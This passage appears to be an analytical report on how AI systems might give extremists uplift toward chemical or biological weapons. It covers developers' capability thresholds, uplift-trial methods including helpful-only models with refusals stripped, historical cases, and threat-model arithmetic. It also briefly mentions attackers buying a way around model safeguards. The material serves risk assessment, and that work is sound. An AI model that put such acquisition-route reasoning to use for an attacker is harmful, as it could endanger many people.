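# How AI could help extremists acquire chemical or biological weapons, and how developers test for it

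## The pathway and the meaning of uplift

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain a scientific paper, plan an experiment and suggest why it failed. These abilities are dual use, meaning they serve legitimate purposes but could also serve harmful ones. A hospital researcher and a terrorist might ask the same chatbot some of the same questions about a virus. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published its first policy on catastrophic risks from AI in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind also have such policies. All three test their models for dangerous abilities and publish results in a system card or similar report, which accompanies a new model and describes its abilities and safety tests.

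A person who wants a chemical or biological weapon may belong to a group or look for one that can help, though discussion of these weapons often centres on a lone amateur who follows a chatbot's instructions. Here, an extremist group means an organised non-state group that pursues an ideological aim and accepts violence as a means. A criminal network is a group of people who supply illegal goods or services for profit, whether or not they share an ideology. Either could help someone obtain a weapon they could never make alone.

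### Chemical and biological weapons

A chemical weapon injures or kills through the toxic effect of a chemical. A biological weapon uses a living agent or virus that causes disease, or a toxin, which is a poison that a living thing produces. The international treaties banning chemical weapons and biological weapons both cover toxins.

Biological weapons can potentially cause harm on a larger scale than chemical weapons because pathogens reproduce. A chemical thins out after release, so the amount released limits the harm. A pathogen multiplies inside the people it infects, and if it also passes from person to person, an outbreak can grow far beyond where it began. Many disease agents do not spread between people, so the potential scale of an attack with one of them is closer to that of a chemical attack.

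Developers' priorities reflect this difference. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) puts biological threats with pandemic potential first. It argues that attackers with chemical weapons would probably need many smaller attacks to cause catastrophic harm, which would give the authorities chances to detect them. OpenAI also ranks biological threats as potentially more severe. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives priority to biological tests and uses their results as the indicator for both kinds of weapon. These rankings are based on worst cases and don't show which kind of weapon an extremist group is more likely to use. Islamic State, for example, used chemical weapons repeatedly in Syria and Iraq.

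Anthropic used to treat radiological and nuclear weapons together with chemical and biological ones. It now leaves radiological and nuclear weapons out of this part of its analysis because lack of materials holds back a would-be nuclear attacker more than lack of knowledge does, whereas knowledge can speed up chemical and biological work much more. This argument is reasonable for attackers who make their own weapons, but someone who buys a finished weapon needs far less of the knowledge that went into it.

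### Four ways to acquire a weapon

Acquisition means making, stealing or buying a weapon, or receiving one from someone who already has it. Many AI evaluations use the word mainly to mean making one.

Making a weapon takes scientific knowledge, materials, equipment and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions convey poorly. Stealing one takes access to a place that holds it, buying one takes money and a willing seller, and being given one takes a donor with a reason to give. Nicolò Miotto, in the European Leadership Network's *The potential terrorist use of large language models* (2024), gives the example of a state sponsor, which could offer a terrorist group materials, expertise or other resources. His example also shows that these routes can overlap, since a group might receive expert help from a sponsor, buy its equipment and still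 have to make the weapon itself.

Other people can contribute to such a plan in three ways. A network can pool its members' skills and money, as Islamic State did when it recruited a specialised team for its chemical weapons programme. It can connect a person to someone who has a weapon, or who has something the person needs to get one. And it can supply someone willing to use the weapon. Miotto writes that intelligence agencies judge a terrorist threat mainly by intent, the purpose that drives the actor, and capability, the ability to plan and carry out an attack. Few people have both the wish to commit mass murder and the skill to make a weapon for it, but a network can combine one person's intent with another's capability.

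An AI system could replace the network or make it more useful. Miotto argued in 2024 that language models might make lone actors less dependent on middlemen who pass on information and on online groups that share instructions. He added that this would make them harder to catch, since such contacts are among the warning signs that expose a plot to the police. He based this forecast on past cases and did not measure how far any model has had this effect. A model could also make a network more useful to the person who turns to it, for instance by helping a group organise or its members communicate across languages. A test of scientific help alone would miss this kind of assistance.

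### Uplift is a comparison

A chatbot can correctly answer a question about a dangerous subject without adding any danger if the person asking could have found the same answer in a library. Researchers therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with an AI system than with the other resources they would have had. The baseline is what people achieve without the system being tested, usually with ordinary internet access. In a typical trial, the organisers split volunteers into two groups, give only one group the AI system, set both the same task and compare the results. The volunteers are often novices, meaning people with little or no specialist training, though some developers also count people with an undergraduate science degree as novices.

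Commercial models refuse many dangerous requests, so a trial with the ordinary version would measure its refusals as well as its knowledge. Developers often use a helpful-only model, a version with the refusals removed, to find out what the system could do if its safeguards failed. The result matters even more for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. The developer cannot withdraw such a model or monitor its use, and so cannot count on the original safeguards staying in place.

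The two common measures of the outcome are the ratio of the result with AI to the result without it, and the difference between the two results in percentage points. An invented example shows how far apart these measures can be. Suppose 100 people attempt each of two tasks without AI, and another 100 attempt each with it.

| Task | Succeed without AI | Succeed with AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
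| Hard task | 1 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 4 times | 3 percentage points |
| Easier task | 50 of 100 | 75 of 100 | 1.5 times | 25 percentage points |

AI quadruples success on the hard task and raises it by only half on the easier one, yet it adds just three successes per hundred people on the hard task, against 25 on the easier one. The number of extra attacks to expect is the difference in success rates multiplied by the number of people who try. The ratio is the better measure of how much the danger has grown compared with what the world has lived with so far. If success means a mass-casualty attack, even three more per hundred attempts is terrible. However, in groups of this size, the gap between one success and four could easily be due to chance.

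The baseline also limits how large a ratio can be. For one of its planning trials, Anthropic set a threshold of 2.8 times the score of the control group, the volunteers who worked without its models. That group scored 25%, so the group with AI would have had to score 70%. If the control group had scored 40%, the AI group would have needed an impossible 112%. Better-informed volunteers in the control group can therefore make a ratio threshold unreachable even if everyone's plans are improving. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is undefined.

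A high score in a planning trial also does not mean that the plan would work, and doubling the score does not double the chance of an attack. Graders mark written plans against a list of criteria, and a plan can earn most of the marks while containing a critical failure, an error that would by itself stop the plan from working.

A modest gain at each step of a plan can greatly raise the chance that the whole plan works. If a plan has five independent steps that must all succeed, and a person has a 50% chance at each, the plan works about 3% of the time. If an AI system raises the chance at every step to 70%, the plan works about 17% of the time, more than five times as often.

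Suppose instead that the last step is to persuade another person to hand something over, with a 1% chance of success that AI does not improve, and the other steps are unchanged. AI then raises the plan's overall chance of success from about 0.06% to 0.24%, which is still almost a fourfold increase but a difference of less than a fifth of a percentage point. If AI also raised the chance of persuasion from 1% to 5%, the overall chance would be five times higher again, but a trial that covered only the four technical steps would not detect that increase.

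Measured uplift also depends on the date of the baseline. OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before chatbots of this kind came into wide use. In the planning trial, Anthropic let the control group search the internet but not use Anthropic's own models. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a novice's chance of success was 10% in 2021 and that each of three later generations of models added four percentage points. The newest model's uplift would be 12 points against the 2021 baseline but only four against its predecessor. A developer that always compared a model with the last one could therefore release many models that each added a little, and never record a large increase. Anthropic tries to deal with a related difficulty in its risk report by assessing both the risk that its systems add to that from other companies' systems and the risk there would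 be if every developer had similar models and practices.

### What the developers' thresholds cover

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, contains two for chemical and biological weapons, which the company calls CB-1 and CB-2.

CB-1 concerns known weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds to "create/obtain and deploy" weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The phrase "create/obtain and deploy" predates the present policy. In October 2024, Anthropic also applied it to radiological and nuclear weapons.

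CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could cause an event as bad as COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026. A model now reaches it if it can substitute for the rare expertise that is the main barrier to developing such weapons. This means that a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, could use the model to do what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists in the world. Such a model would in effect replace a recruit, and finding recruits is one of the functions of networks. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had still described the threat as a team that would "create/obtain and deploy" a novel weapon. The revised threshold covers design and deployment but no longer includes obtaining a weapon.

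OpenAI calls its lower threshold High. A model reaches it by giving novices, whom OpenAI defines as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, enabling them to "create known biological or chemical threats". A model reaches the upper threshold, Critical, if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the full engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention once it has the right equipment. In OpenAI's simpler explanation, High models amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical models open new ones. Severe harm here means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

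These definitions may change. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising the framework. OpenAI was still applying the existing version on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

"Create" is narrower than "create/obtain", and OpenAI uses broader language elsewhere in the same document, where it lists help with the "development of or access to a nuclear threat" among the risks it is still studying. The document does not mention access to chemical or biological weapons in this way. In the system card for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, OpenAI gave the High threshold as helping a novice "to create severe biological harm". That wording could cover a weapon obtained from someone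 else, though the formal definition does not mention one. Google DeepMind's first threshold in this area, in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, does not depend on how people get the weapon. It is uplift to people with low to moderate resources that leads to additional expected harm on a severe scale.

Anthropic's wording is thus the most explicit about the part of the pathway that involves other people. Someone who buys a weapon from a criminal network has obtained it, and so has a member of an extremist group who receives one from a sponsor. The slash alone might not justify this reading, since Anthropic heads the same entry "production" and may have meant little more than making. But in its risk report, Anthropic describes the threat as individuals or small groups using AI to "gain access to" chemical or biological weapons, which fits all four ways of acquiring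 one.

On the plain meaning of the words, a model that significantly helped a novice get a catastrophic weapon from someone else and use it would count towards CB-1, even if it taught the novice no biology. Whether developers would notice depends on whether their tests cover obtaining a weapon from other people or only making one.

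## Extremist groups that sought these weapons

Since 1990, people acting for an ideological cause have carried out or attempted more than 200 attacks with chemicals and 28 with biological agents. These figures come from *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025), which summarises databases on non-state use of such weapons kept by START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. Binder counts 546 deaths and at least 5,845 injuries across all the attacks, including a few with radioactive material. A few organised groups account for much of this activity.

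### Four groups and their weapons

The Rajneeshees, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, ran a commune of several thousand people in Oregon. In 1984 some of them contaminated salad bars in local restaurants with salmonella, a bacterium that causes food poisoning, to keep voters at home during a local election. Miotto, who reviews past cases for the European Leadership Network, reports that 751 people fell ill and nobody died. The group grew the bacterium itself at the commune. It needed little skill because it had chosen an agent that sickens many people and kills few. Health investigators at first blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers. The plot came to light a year later, when Rajneesh fell out with his closest aides and publicly accused them, and detectives then established the real cause.

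Aum Shinrikyo, an apocalyptic cult, had about 10,000 members in Japan, great wealth, and many scientists and engineers. It made its own chemical weapons and tried to make biological ones. In March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Miotto thinks the cult's crude methods limited the casualties. The cult was also short of time. Japanese courts found that its leader, Shoko Asahara, ordered the attack to head off a police raid he expected. Aum's attempts at biological attacks failed, and Miotto thinks the main reason was that its lead biologist lacked tacit knowledge.

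Al-Qaeda had money, training camps and the protection of the Taliban government in Afghanistan. The US commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 found that a member with a degree in biology had spent several months trying to grow anthrax bacteria in a laboratory near Kandahar. Al-Qaeda lost its refuge in the American-led invasion later that year. *Chemical Terrorism* (2024), a report by the National Academies, the scientific bodies that advise the US government, attributes 16 chemical incidents to al-Qaeda between 1990 and 2020. However, the report's list of the most frequent users of chemical agents omits al-Qaeda, though it includes groups with as few as two uses. Al-Qaeda's affiliate in Iraq carried out a series of chemical attacks in 2007, which Binder identifies as one of three large surges since 1990. Aum was responsible for the first and Islamic State for the last.

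Islamic State governed territory and could work on weapons there without hiding from the police. While it held the Iraqi city of Mosul, between 2014 and 2017, it carried out at least 76 chemical attacks in Iraq and Syria, by Miotto's count. A specialised team it recruited produced mustard agent, which blisters the skin and damages the lungs. In 2015 Islamic State became the first terrorist group to both produce a banned chemical warfare agent and deliver it by missile. The attacks still caused relatively few casualties, which Miotto attributes to how few members had the advanced training needed to make anything more dangerous than low-grade mustard.

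Islamic State also tried to help supporters abroad. In 2017 a controller in Syria directed a cell in Sydney, and Miotto reports that the organisation sent the cell online instructions for making toxic chemicals and smuggled materials to it, including explosives, without detection. According to Binder, the cell first considered a chemical attack, then tried to place a bomb on an aircraft instead. When that failed, it returned to the chemical plan before the authorities stopped it. Islamic State supplied expertise and materials, as a state sponsor might, but the cell still had to make the weapon itself.

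### Attempts to buy

There is no good evidence that any of these four groups bought a finished chemical or biological weapon or received one from a state. Individuals have tried to buy one. In 2015 a London jury convicted Mohammed Ali, a computer programmer from Liverpool, of trying to buy the toxin ricin from a seller he found online. The seller was an undercover FBI agent, who sent him a harmless powder, and the judge sentenced Ali to eight years in prison. No terrorist group was involved, but an extremist who tried to buy a weapon online to avoid most of the science would also risk dealing with a seller who might be a police officer.

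Police also stop plots in less elaborate ways. *CBRN Terrorism Interdictions (1990-2016) and Areas for Future Inquiry*, an article in *Perspectives on Terrorism*, examines cases in which the authorities kept non-state actors from obtaining or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Successes often came from surveillance, or from searches for which the police already had grounds. The reasons for other successes remain unknown, but they affect the plausibility of Miotto's forecast that chatbots could make lone plotters harder to catch. The forecast is more plausible if many plots fail because an accomplice talks or a supplier becomes suspicious than if they fail because the plotter buys something conspicuous.

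### What the databases count

The number of incidents depends heavily on the definition. START's *Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) database* held 517 events from 1990 to 2016. START included attacks, failed attempts to use an agent, plots and "proto-plots", which are early signs of interest such as hiring a scientist who specialises in weapons. It excluded hoaxes. It also excluded purely criminal poisonings, because it counted only events with an ideological motive.

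START has since turned POICN into an online database, the *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Data Portal*, which it continues to update. Binder's figures come from this version, which contained 593 events by June 2024. Of these, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, and the rest, more than half, were plots that never reached an attempt. About 77% of all events involved a chemical agent and 22% a biological one. These figures overlap because plotters in 51 cases explored both.

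The Global Terrorism Database, which START also runs, covers a longer period, and the incidents researchers take from it are attacks, not plots. An analysis of it cited by the National Academies found 292 uses of chemical agents between 1970 and 2015. POICN contains roughly 400 chemical incidents between 1990 and 2020, but an agent was used in only about half of them, so counting them all as attacks would roughly double the number of attacks.

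The National Academies also break down the POICN incidents by group:

| Group | Chemical incidents, including plots | Actual uses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Islamic State | 43 | 31 |
| Aum Shinrikyo | 28 | 16 |
| Chechen rebels | 28 | 7 |
| East Turkistan Liberation Organization | 21 | 21 |
| Khmer Rouge | 18 | 15 |
| Taliban | 18 | 17 |
| Al-Qaeda | 16 | Not among the most frequent users |
| Tamil Tigers | 11 | 8 |

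Five groups in this table account for 100 of the roughly 200 recorded uses. The total is therefore a poor measure of how often a typical extremist group uses chemicals, because most groups never do and a few do so repeatedly.

Some of the counts are also less reliable than others. The East Turkistan Liberation Organization, a Uyghur separatist group, ranks second for uses. Binder notes that the Chinese government reported 22 events by a single group in 1998, and only two other events between 1990 and 2024. Based on the numbers, this is probably the same group. If so, its high rank comes from one government's reports about a single year.

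The count for Islamic State may err in the other direction. POICN lists 31 uses by the group, while Miotto counts 76 attacks. Even the newer database lists only 51 attacks in Iraq and Syria by all non-state groups since 1990. Stricter standards of evidence may explain part of the gap. On its START data portal, the centre criticises other datasets for treating all sources as equally reliable and making little effort to confirm that events took place.

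### How often groups made, stole, bought or received a weapon

Researchers have recorded how weapons were acquired, but Binder's summary doesn't show how many were made, stolen, bought or received as gifts. The types of chemical used give a rough idea. According to the National Academies, at least 90 of the roughly 200 uses involved toxic industrial chemicals or materials. Industry already produces these in large amounts, so the attackers had probably bought, stolen or seized what they used. Nobody sells sarin or mustard agent on the open market, so Aum and Islamic State had to make theirs.

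The analysis of the Global Terrorism Database found that attacks with industrial chemicals were much less lethal than attacks with nerve agents. Many groups have avoided the difficult science by using something that already existed, and so have usually ended up with a weaker weapon. The histories of these groups contain no clear example of a successful plot to obtain a finished nerve agent from someone else, which would have avoided the science without weakening the weapon.

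The National Academies found that most perpetrators in the POICN database, whether they worked alone or in a team, acquired a chemical agent and made some sort of weapon. This finding covers very crude devices as well as military agents. It excludes proto-plots, so it describes only people who had already formed a clear intention.

Among those that showed interest in chemical weapons, organisations were more likely than individuals to use them. POICN lists 78 such organisations by name, of which 28 (36%) used a chemical weapon, compared with eight of 38 individuals (21%). This suggests that belonging to a group helps, but an organisation can also try many times over the years and is counted as a user after one success. The perpetrators of another 58 uses are unknown.

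Holding territory also seems to help. At least 122 of the 284 attacks in Binder's data, or 43%, took place near an active insurgency. Insurgents often have more resources than terrorists in hiding, and a more stable place to work. Binder argues that researchers have confused insurgents and terrorists for decades. An insurgent who uses a chemical to clear a trench has a different purpose from a cell that wants to kill civilians in a distant city, and may need only a fairly weak agent.

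These data include criminals only where an ideological motive is possible, so START has built a separate database for them. It contains only 71 events so far, mostly from 2014 to 2023, but they caused at least 3,180 injuries and 64 deaths. Individuals were responsible for 87% of the events. One criminal organisation was responsible for five other events, in which it released an irritant chemical in Hawaiian nightclubs between 2015 and 2017. It got the chemical through a legitimate company in its own enterprise and by burgling competitors.

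Binder thinks it is reasonable to ask whether an ideologically motivated group could do the same. Such an organisation would be useful to an extremist because of its access, and the Hawaiian group needed no scientific breakthrough to get what it used. Insiders appear throughout the criminal data, either diverting materials or using their own workplace to mount an attack. Binder also finds that the rare cases of sophisticated biological work were all criminal and involved insiders. But the criminals Binder describes used the agents themselves, often against the public to indirectly harm an employer or business rival, so these cases don't show that criminals sell such weapons to extremists.

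### Whether groups lacked knowledge or organisation

A chatbot that explains science well could remove the main obstacle if extremist groups failed because they did not know enough. It would help much less if they failed because they could not keep a secret, hold a team together or justify the effort.

Miotto considers knowledge the most important factor. He points to Aum's failure with biological weapons and Islamic State's failure to progress beyond low-grade mustard. He also sees a warning in a plot uncovered in Cologne in 2018, in which people with no prior expertise produced ricin with the help of online tutorials. Written instructions evidently got them as far as making the toxin, but killing large numbers of people with it would have been much harder.

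Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian put more weight on organisation. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), their brief for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes terrorist groups as conservative organisations that work with few resources and under constant pressure. Guns and several types of bomb already work, and they accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. A new weapon may fail and waste scarce money. It also needs testing, which gives the security services more chances to notice or infiltrate the group.

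Many groups also have reasons to reject these weapons even if they could get them. Byman and Subrahmanian note that even Islamic State had supporters it would not have wanted to infect. The National Academies add fear of retaliation, ideological objections and the danger to the people handling the agent. They describe the decision as a series of choices, with most groups dropping out at each one. A group must first want to innovate, then prefer a new weapon to a new tactic, such as flying an airliner into a building, and finally prefer a chemical weapon to other unusual ones.

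The record of abandoned plots fits this account but doesn't prove it. Binder counts 32 plots that the plotters gave up voluntarily, at least 12 of which led to a plot with conventional weapons. The plotters in those cases still wanted to attack and chose an easier method. But a weapon may seem like a poor choice because the plotters don't know how to make it. The National Academies list the belief that such weapons are too difficult as one reason groups avoid them. An AI system could change that belief, rightly or wrongly, before it gave anyone a working plan.

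Killing with crude poisons has required little knowledge. Binder identifies 12 individuals whose plots each killed at least five people, for a total of 203 deaths. All 12 had criminal rather than ideological motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. People with little training can therefore kill several victims if they are determined and have access to a poison, but killing thousands is a different problem.

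Binder concludes that the perpetrators in his data generally lack significant chemical or biological skills. His team knows the educational level of only 148 of the 541 people in its database of individuals, and 105 of those had at least some university education. Medicine, including pharmacology, was the most common field. This does not contradict his conclusion, since a degree in one subject may be of little use in another. Journalists may also be more likely to mention a plotter's education when the plotter is a doctor. But "unskilled" is an uncertain description of the group because most of their backgrounds are unknown.

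The most ambitious programmes give the best evidence that expertise matters. Aum made a nerve agent but failed with biological weapons, and its organisation cannot easily explain the difference, because it had the same leader, money and secretive membership in both efforts. Islamic State had territory, a dedicated team and a willingness to use what it made. It had therefore overcome many of the obstacles that Byman and Subrahmanian describe, but it still did not produce nerve agents. Al-Qaeda's laboratory supports their argument, because the invasion ended the work before anyone could learn whether its biologist would have succeeded.

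The two explanations also overlap, because a group that lacks knowledge has to recruit people who have it, and every recruit might talk, quarrel or turn out to be an informant. As an invented example, suppose each member independently has a 5% chance of exposing the plot. A team of ten would stay hidden about 60% of the time, and a team of five about 77% of the time. An AI system that replaced five specialists would make the group more secure as well as more knowledgeable. Byman and Subrahmanian partly agree, writing that AI may let smaller actors perform tasks that once required larger organisations, but they argue that it does not replace the trust, money and practical experience that advanced operations need.

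Lack of knowledge thus explains why groups failed to build highly lethal weapons better than it explains why attacks are rare. Most groups never seriously tried, and AI would have to change their aims before its scientific help mattered. The groups most likely to benefit already want mass casualties and have no supporters to lose, which is why Byman and Subrahmanian see the greater danger in cults and nihilistic individuals. A cult as rich as Aum could hire scientists, but an isolated nihilist could not. The same AI system might therefore help the nihilist more, yet still leave that person far less capable than Aum was.

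### The limits of a small record

Researchers mostly learn about these weapons when an attack happens or police make an arrest. A group that quietly obtained an agent but never used it would not appear in any database. Neither would an attack that everyone mistook for an accident or a natural outbreak, as investigators in Oregon did for a year. Binder suspects that some people who carried out ordinary bombings had earlier considered a chemical or biological attack, but nobody has shown how many.

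The available sources distort the geographic picture. START uses only public material, and 35% of the people in its database of individuals operated in the United States. Binder thinks this reflects the openness of American courts more than an unusual number of American plotters. The number of deaths is unknown for 28 of the 284 attacks, and the number of injuries is unknown for 38. NDU Press (2018), the publishing arm of the US National Defense University, mentions doubts about either the intentions or the casualties in several well-known incidents, including a poisoning by the Khmer Rouge in 1996.

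Stings also make the record harder to interpret, because a would-be buyer who contacts an undercover officer counts as a failure even though that person might otherwise have found a real seller. Such cases show that some people want to buy these weapons and that the police can catch them, but they don't show what share of attempted purchases the police intercept, because successful purchases that stay secret leave no record.

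Binder finds no attack or attempted attack since 2011 with any biological agent other than a toxin, but this offers only limited reassurance. If such attacks occurred at random, at a constant average rate of one every four years, and researchers noticed all of them, there would still be roughly a 5% chance of seeing none in the twelve and a half years from the start of 2012 to June 2024. The record is therefore much stronger evidence against frequent attacks than against rare ones, and for a disease that could spread from person to person, a rare attack is the main concern.

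Ideologically motivated events of all kinds have become less common since about 2000, apart from surges such as those in Iraq and Syria. The last year with more than ten events was 2017, and every attack recorded since 2021 took place in Ukraine or Russia. Almost all of these events happened before capable chatbots existed, so they provide a baseline for what groups managed without them. The low numbers since 2017 don't indicate how well a group as determined as Aum would do with a chatbot's help.

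## Threat models and expert forecasts

Chemical and biological attacks are too rare for analysts to estimate AI's effect by counting them. Analysts rely instead on threat models, which set out who might attack, what steps an attack would require and how much harm could follow. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) uses a simple model for catastrophic terrorism, which multiplies the number of attempts by the share that succeed and by the harm a successful attack does. AI could raise any of the three.

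### Steps and routes

Analysts can estimate a plan's chance of success by dividing it into steps and multiplying the chances of success at each step, given that all the earlier ones have succeeded. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) does this for cyberattacks, and the same method applies to weapons. Broadly, someone who wants a weapon must choose a route that could work, complete it and avoid arrest throughout, and the plan ends if any of these fails.

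Because the steps multiply, help with any one of them can raise the total only so far. If people complete a step with probability p, perfect help raises that probability to 1, which multiplies the total by at most 1/p. That could double the total for a step that succeeds half the time, or multiply it by 50 for one that succeeds 2% of the time. These limits also multiply, so help with two steps that succeed 50% and 10% of the time could multiply the total by up to 20. A high score on a biology test is therefore weak evidence of danger until someone knows how often people without AI fail at the step it tests.

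Alternative routes need a different formula, because a person who fails at one may succeed at another. Anterola and colleagues multiply the chances that each route fails and subtract the result from 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person has a 0.02 chance of making a weapon and a 0.01 chance of obtaining one from other people, and that the two are independent. The chance of acquiring a weapon by either route is:

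P = 1 − (1 − 0.02)(1 − 0.01) = 0.0298

If AI triples the chance of making a weapon and leaves the chance of the other route unchanged, the total chance becomes 1 − (1 − 0.06)(1 − 0.01) = 0.0694, about 2.3 times the original. The table shows this case and two others.

| Effect of AI | Making | Obtaining from others | Either route | Increase in total | Increase found by a test of making alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
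| None | 2% | 1% | 2.98% | None | None |
| Triples making | 6% | 1% | 6.94% | 2.3 times | 3 times |
| Triples obtaining | 2% | 3% | 4.94% | 1.7 times | None |
| Triples both | 6% | 3% | 8.82% | 3 times | 3 times |

A test that measures only whether AI helps people make a weapon overstates the overall increase when AI helps only with making, and fails to detect any increase when AI helps only with obtaining. If AI raised the chance of obtaining a weapon from 1% to 10% and left the chance of making one unchanged, the total chance would roughly quadruple to 11.8%, but the test would show no uplift.

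The two routes are unlikely to be independent, since money and determination help with both. That hardly matters in this example, because the original total must lie between 2% and 3% however the two chances are related. The two chances themselves are a much greater source of uncertainty, and nobody has a good estimate of the second.

AI could also change how many people try. If a chatbot convinced twice as many people that they could acquire a weapon, the expected number of attacks would double, even if the chatbot gave them no useful help. A trial cannot measure this effect, because the organisers tell every volunteer to attempt the task.

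### Lone actors, organised groups and insiders

The same AI system can help some people much more than others. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a research review, compares three kinds of attacker. Lone actors mainly gain information and help with problems, but still lack expertise and practical ability. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment, so they are better able to act on new information. Insiders, who already have authorised access to a laboratory or its materials, can get past the checks that stop outsiders, so an AI model's safeguards are less useful against them.

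The review also distinguishes between levels of training. People with some university biology may gain more than complete novices because they can ask more precise questions and recognise bad answers. Experts in a neighbouring field can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists mostly gain speed. A state programme is already capable, so it might gain little in relative terms, but a small improvement could matter more there because it has the staff and equipment to exploit it.

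These comparisons are plausible, but they are based more on reasoning than on measurement. None of the trials that Chan and colleagues review gave lone actors, organised groups and insiders the same task and compared the results. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing uplift across studies with such different tasks, and want future evaluations to report it separately for each kind of user.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares an actor's capacity to cause harm to a ladder. Every actor starts with some rungs, AI adds others, and the missing rungs keep the actor from causing harm. An AI system might add many rungs to a novice's ladder and still leave it far too short, or add the one rung that a capable group lacked. The guide therefore recommends measuring how a model changes a credible path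 to harm, as well as whether it can perform a task.

### Whether AI could replace a recruit

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has argued that very few people both know how to make a biological weapon and want to use one. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on methods for analysing AI risk, uses his argument to build a scenario in which AI gives people who want to use such a weapon the skills to make it.

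An extremist group can also get the expertise it lacks by recruiting a specialist, but this is difficult because it has to find someone who has the right knowledge, shares its aims and will not go to the police. If the group has a 5% chance of doing this safely, an AI system that fully replaced the specialist could make the whole plan up to 20 times as likely to succeed by removing this step. Kempkey and colleagues think AI would also appeal to someone working alone, who could get guidance that adapts to their questions without involving an accomplice. They think this is likely to increase both the number of attempts and the share that succeed.

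However, besides knowledge, a recruited scientist may bring practical skill, access to a laboratory or a plausible reason to order equipment, and an AI system that only gives advice replaces none of these. The argument that AI could substitute for a specialist is therefore strongest for a group that already has skilled members but lacks one area of knowledge, and weakest for an isolated person who lacks nearly everything.

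AI is also a poor substitute for trust between strangers. A buyer and seller must each believe that the other is not an undercover officer, and the buyer must also believe that the seller is not a fraud. In criminal and extremist circles, this confidence usually comes from shared history or from someone who will vouch for a newcomer. A chatbot can write a persuasive message, but it cannot vouch for the sender. If everyone can easily produce persuasive messages, sensible criminals should give them less weight.

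AI also cannot remove the risk of informers from a plan that depends on another person. Replacing recruits with a chatbot leaves fewer people who might talk, but someone who buys a weapon still has to deal with at least one other person. If there is a 50% chance that this person works with the police, technical help cannot raise the plan's chance of success above 50%. Anthropic reasons similarly about whether an attacker might buy a way around its safeguards on the black market. It thinks this is unlikely, partly because the purchase would increase the risk of detection.

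Kempkey and colleagues suggest that AI could make cooperation between groups easier by shortening the decades of training, funding and supply that states have needed to build networks of allied militants. They call an increase in attacks by this route "a realistic possibility", but are less confident in this than in their other findings because they know of no case in which AI has enabled previously infeasible cooperation. They also warn that their ratings measure only their confidence that a risk will rise, not the size of the increase, so even a rating of "highly likely" could describe a very small effect.

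### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Specialists disagree about how much making a weapon depends on practical skill. If written instructions were enough, a chatbot that explained them clearly would remove most of the difficulty. Chan and colleagues conclude that tacit knowledge and physical work remain substantial barriers, citing studies in which AI helped less with laboratory work than with work on a computer. They also cite an analysis whose authors think that researchers have exaggerated these barriers and that current models can guide a user accurately through a demanding virology procedure.

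Part of the disagreement concerns what AI can teach. Experienced scientists know many things they rarely write down but could explain if asked, such as why an experiment probably failed. A chatbot that answers follow-up questions may convey this knowledge much better than a manual. Steady hands and good laboratory habits come only with practice, though advice can make the practice more efficient. Accurate answers are therefore good evidence that a model can explain a procedure, but much weaker evidence that a novice could carry it out.

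Practical experience also matters outside the laboratory. Kempkey and colleagues describe tacit knowledge that people acquire in wars, including how to use a technology under real conditions and combine it with existing tactics. Their example is the spread of drone attacks by Mexican cartels, from five in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023. They conclude that conflicts have so far spread human skill rather than knowledge from AI. Press reports later described cartel members seeking drone training in Ukraine, but the growth in attacks began before those reports, so it cannot be attributed to that training. The example does suggest one reason why a would-be attacker with a capable chatbot might still want a network of experienced people.

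Measurement has not settled how much tacit knowledge matters. The Federation of American Scientists (2026), reporting on discussions with specialists in January, says uplift is hard to quantify partly because of tacit knowledge, uncertain biological data and conditions that vary from place to place. Anthropic acknowledges that experts disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge, and says it has to test its models on safer substitutes for the dangerous tasks. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review, recommended more precise threat models and experiments with clear controls and realistic conditions. It also recommended paying more attention to AI tools built for biology than to general-purpose chatbots.

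All of this applies mainly to making a weapon. A person who receives a finished one still has to store and use it without harming themselves or attracting attention. But if tacit knowledge is a high barrier to making a weapon, other ways of acquiring one would be relatively more important.

### How readily terrorists adopt technology

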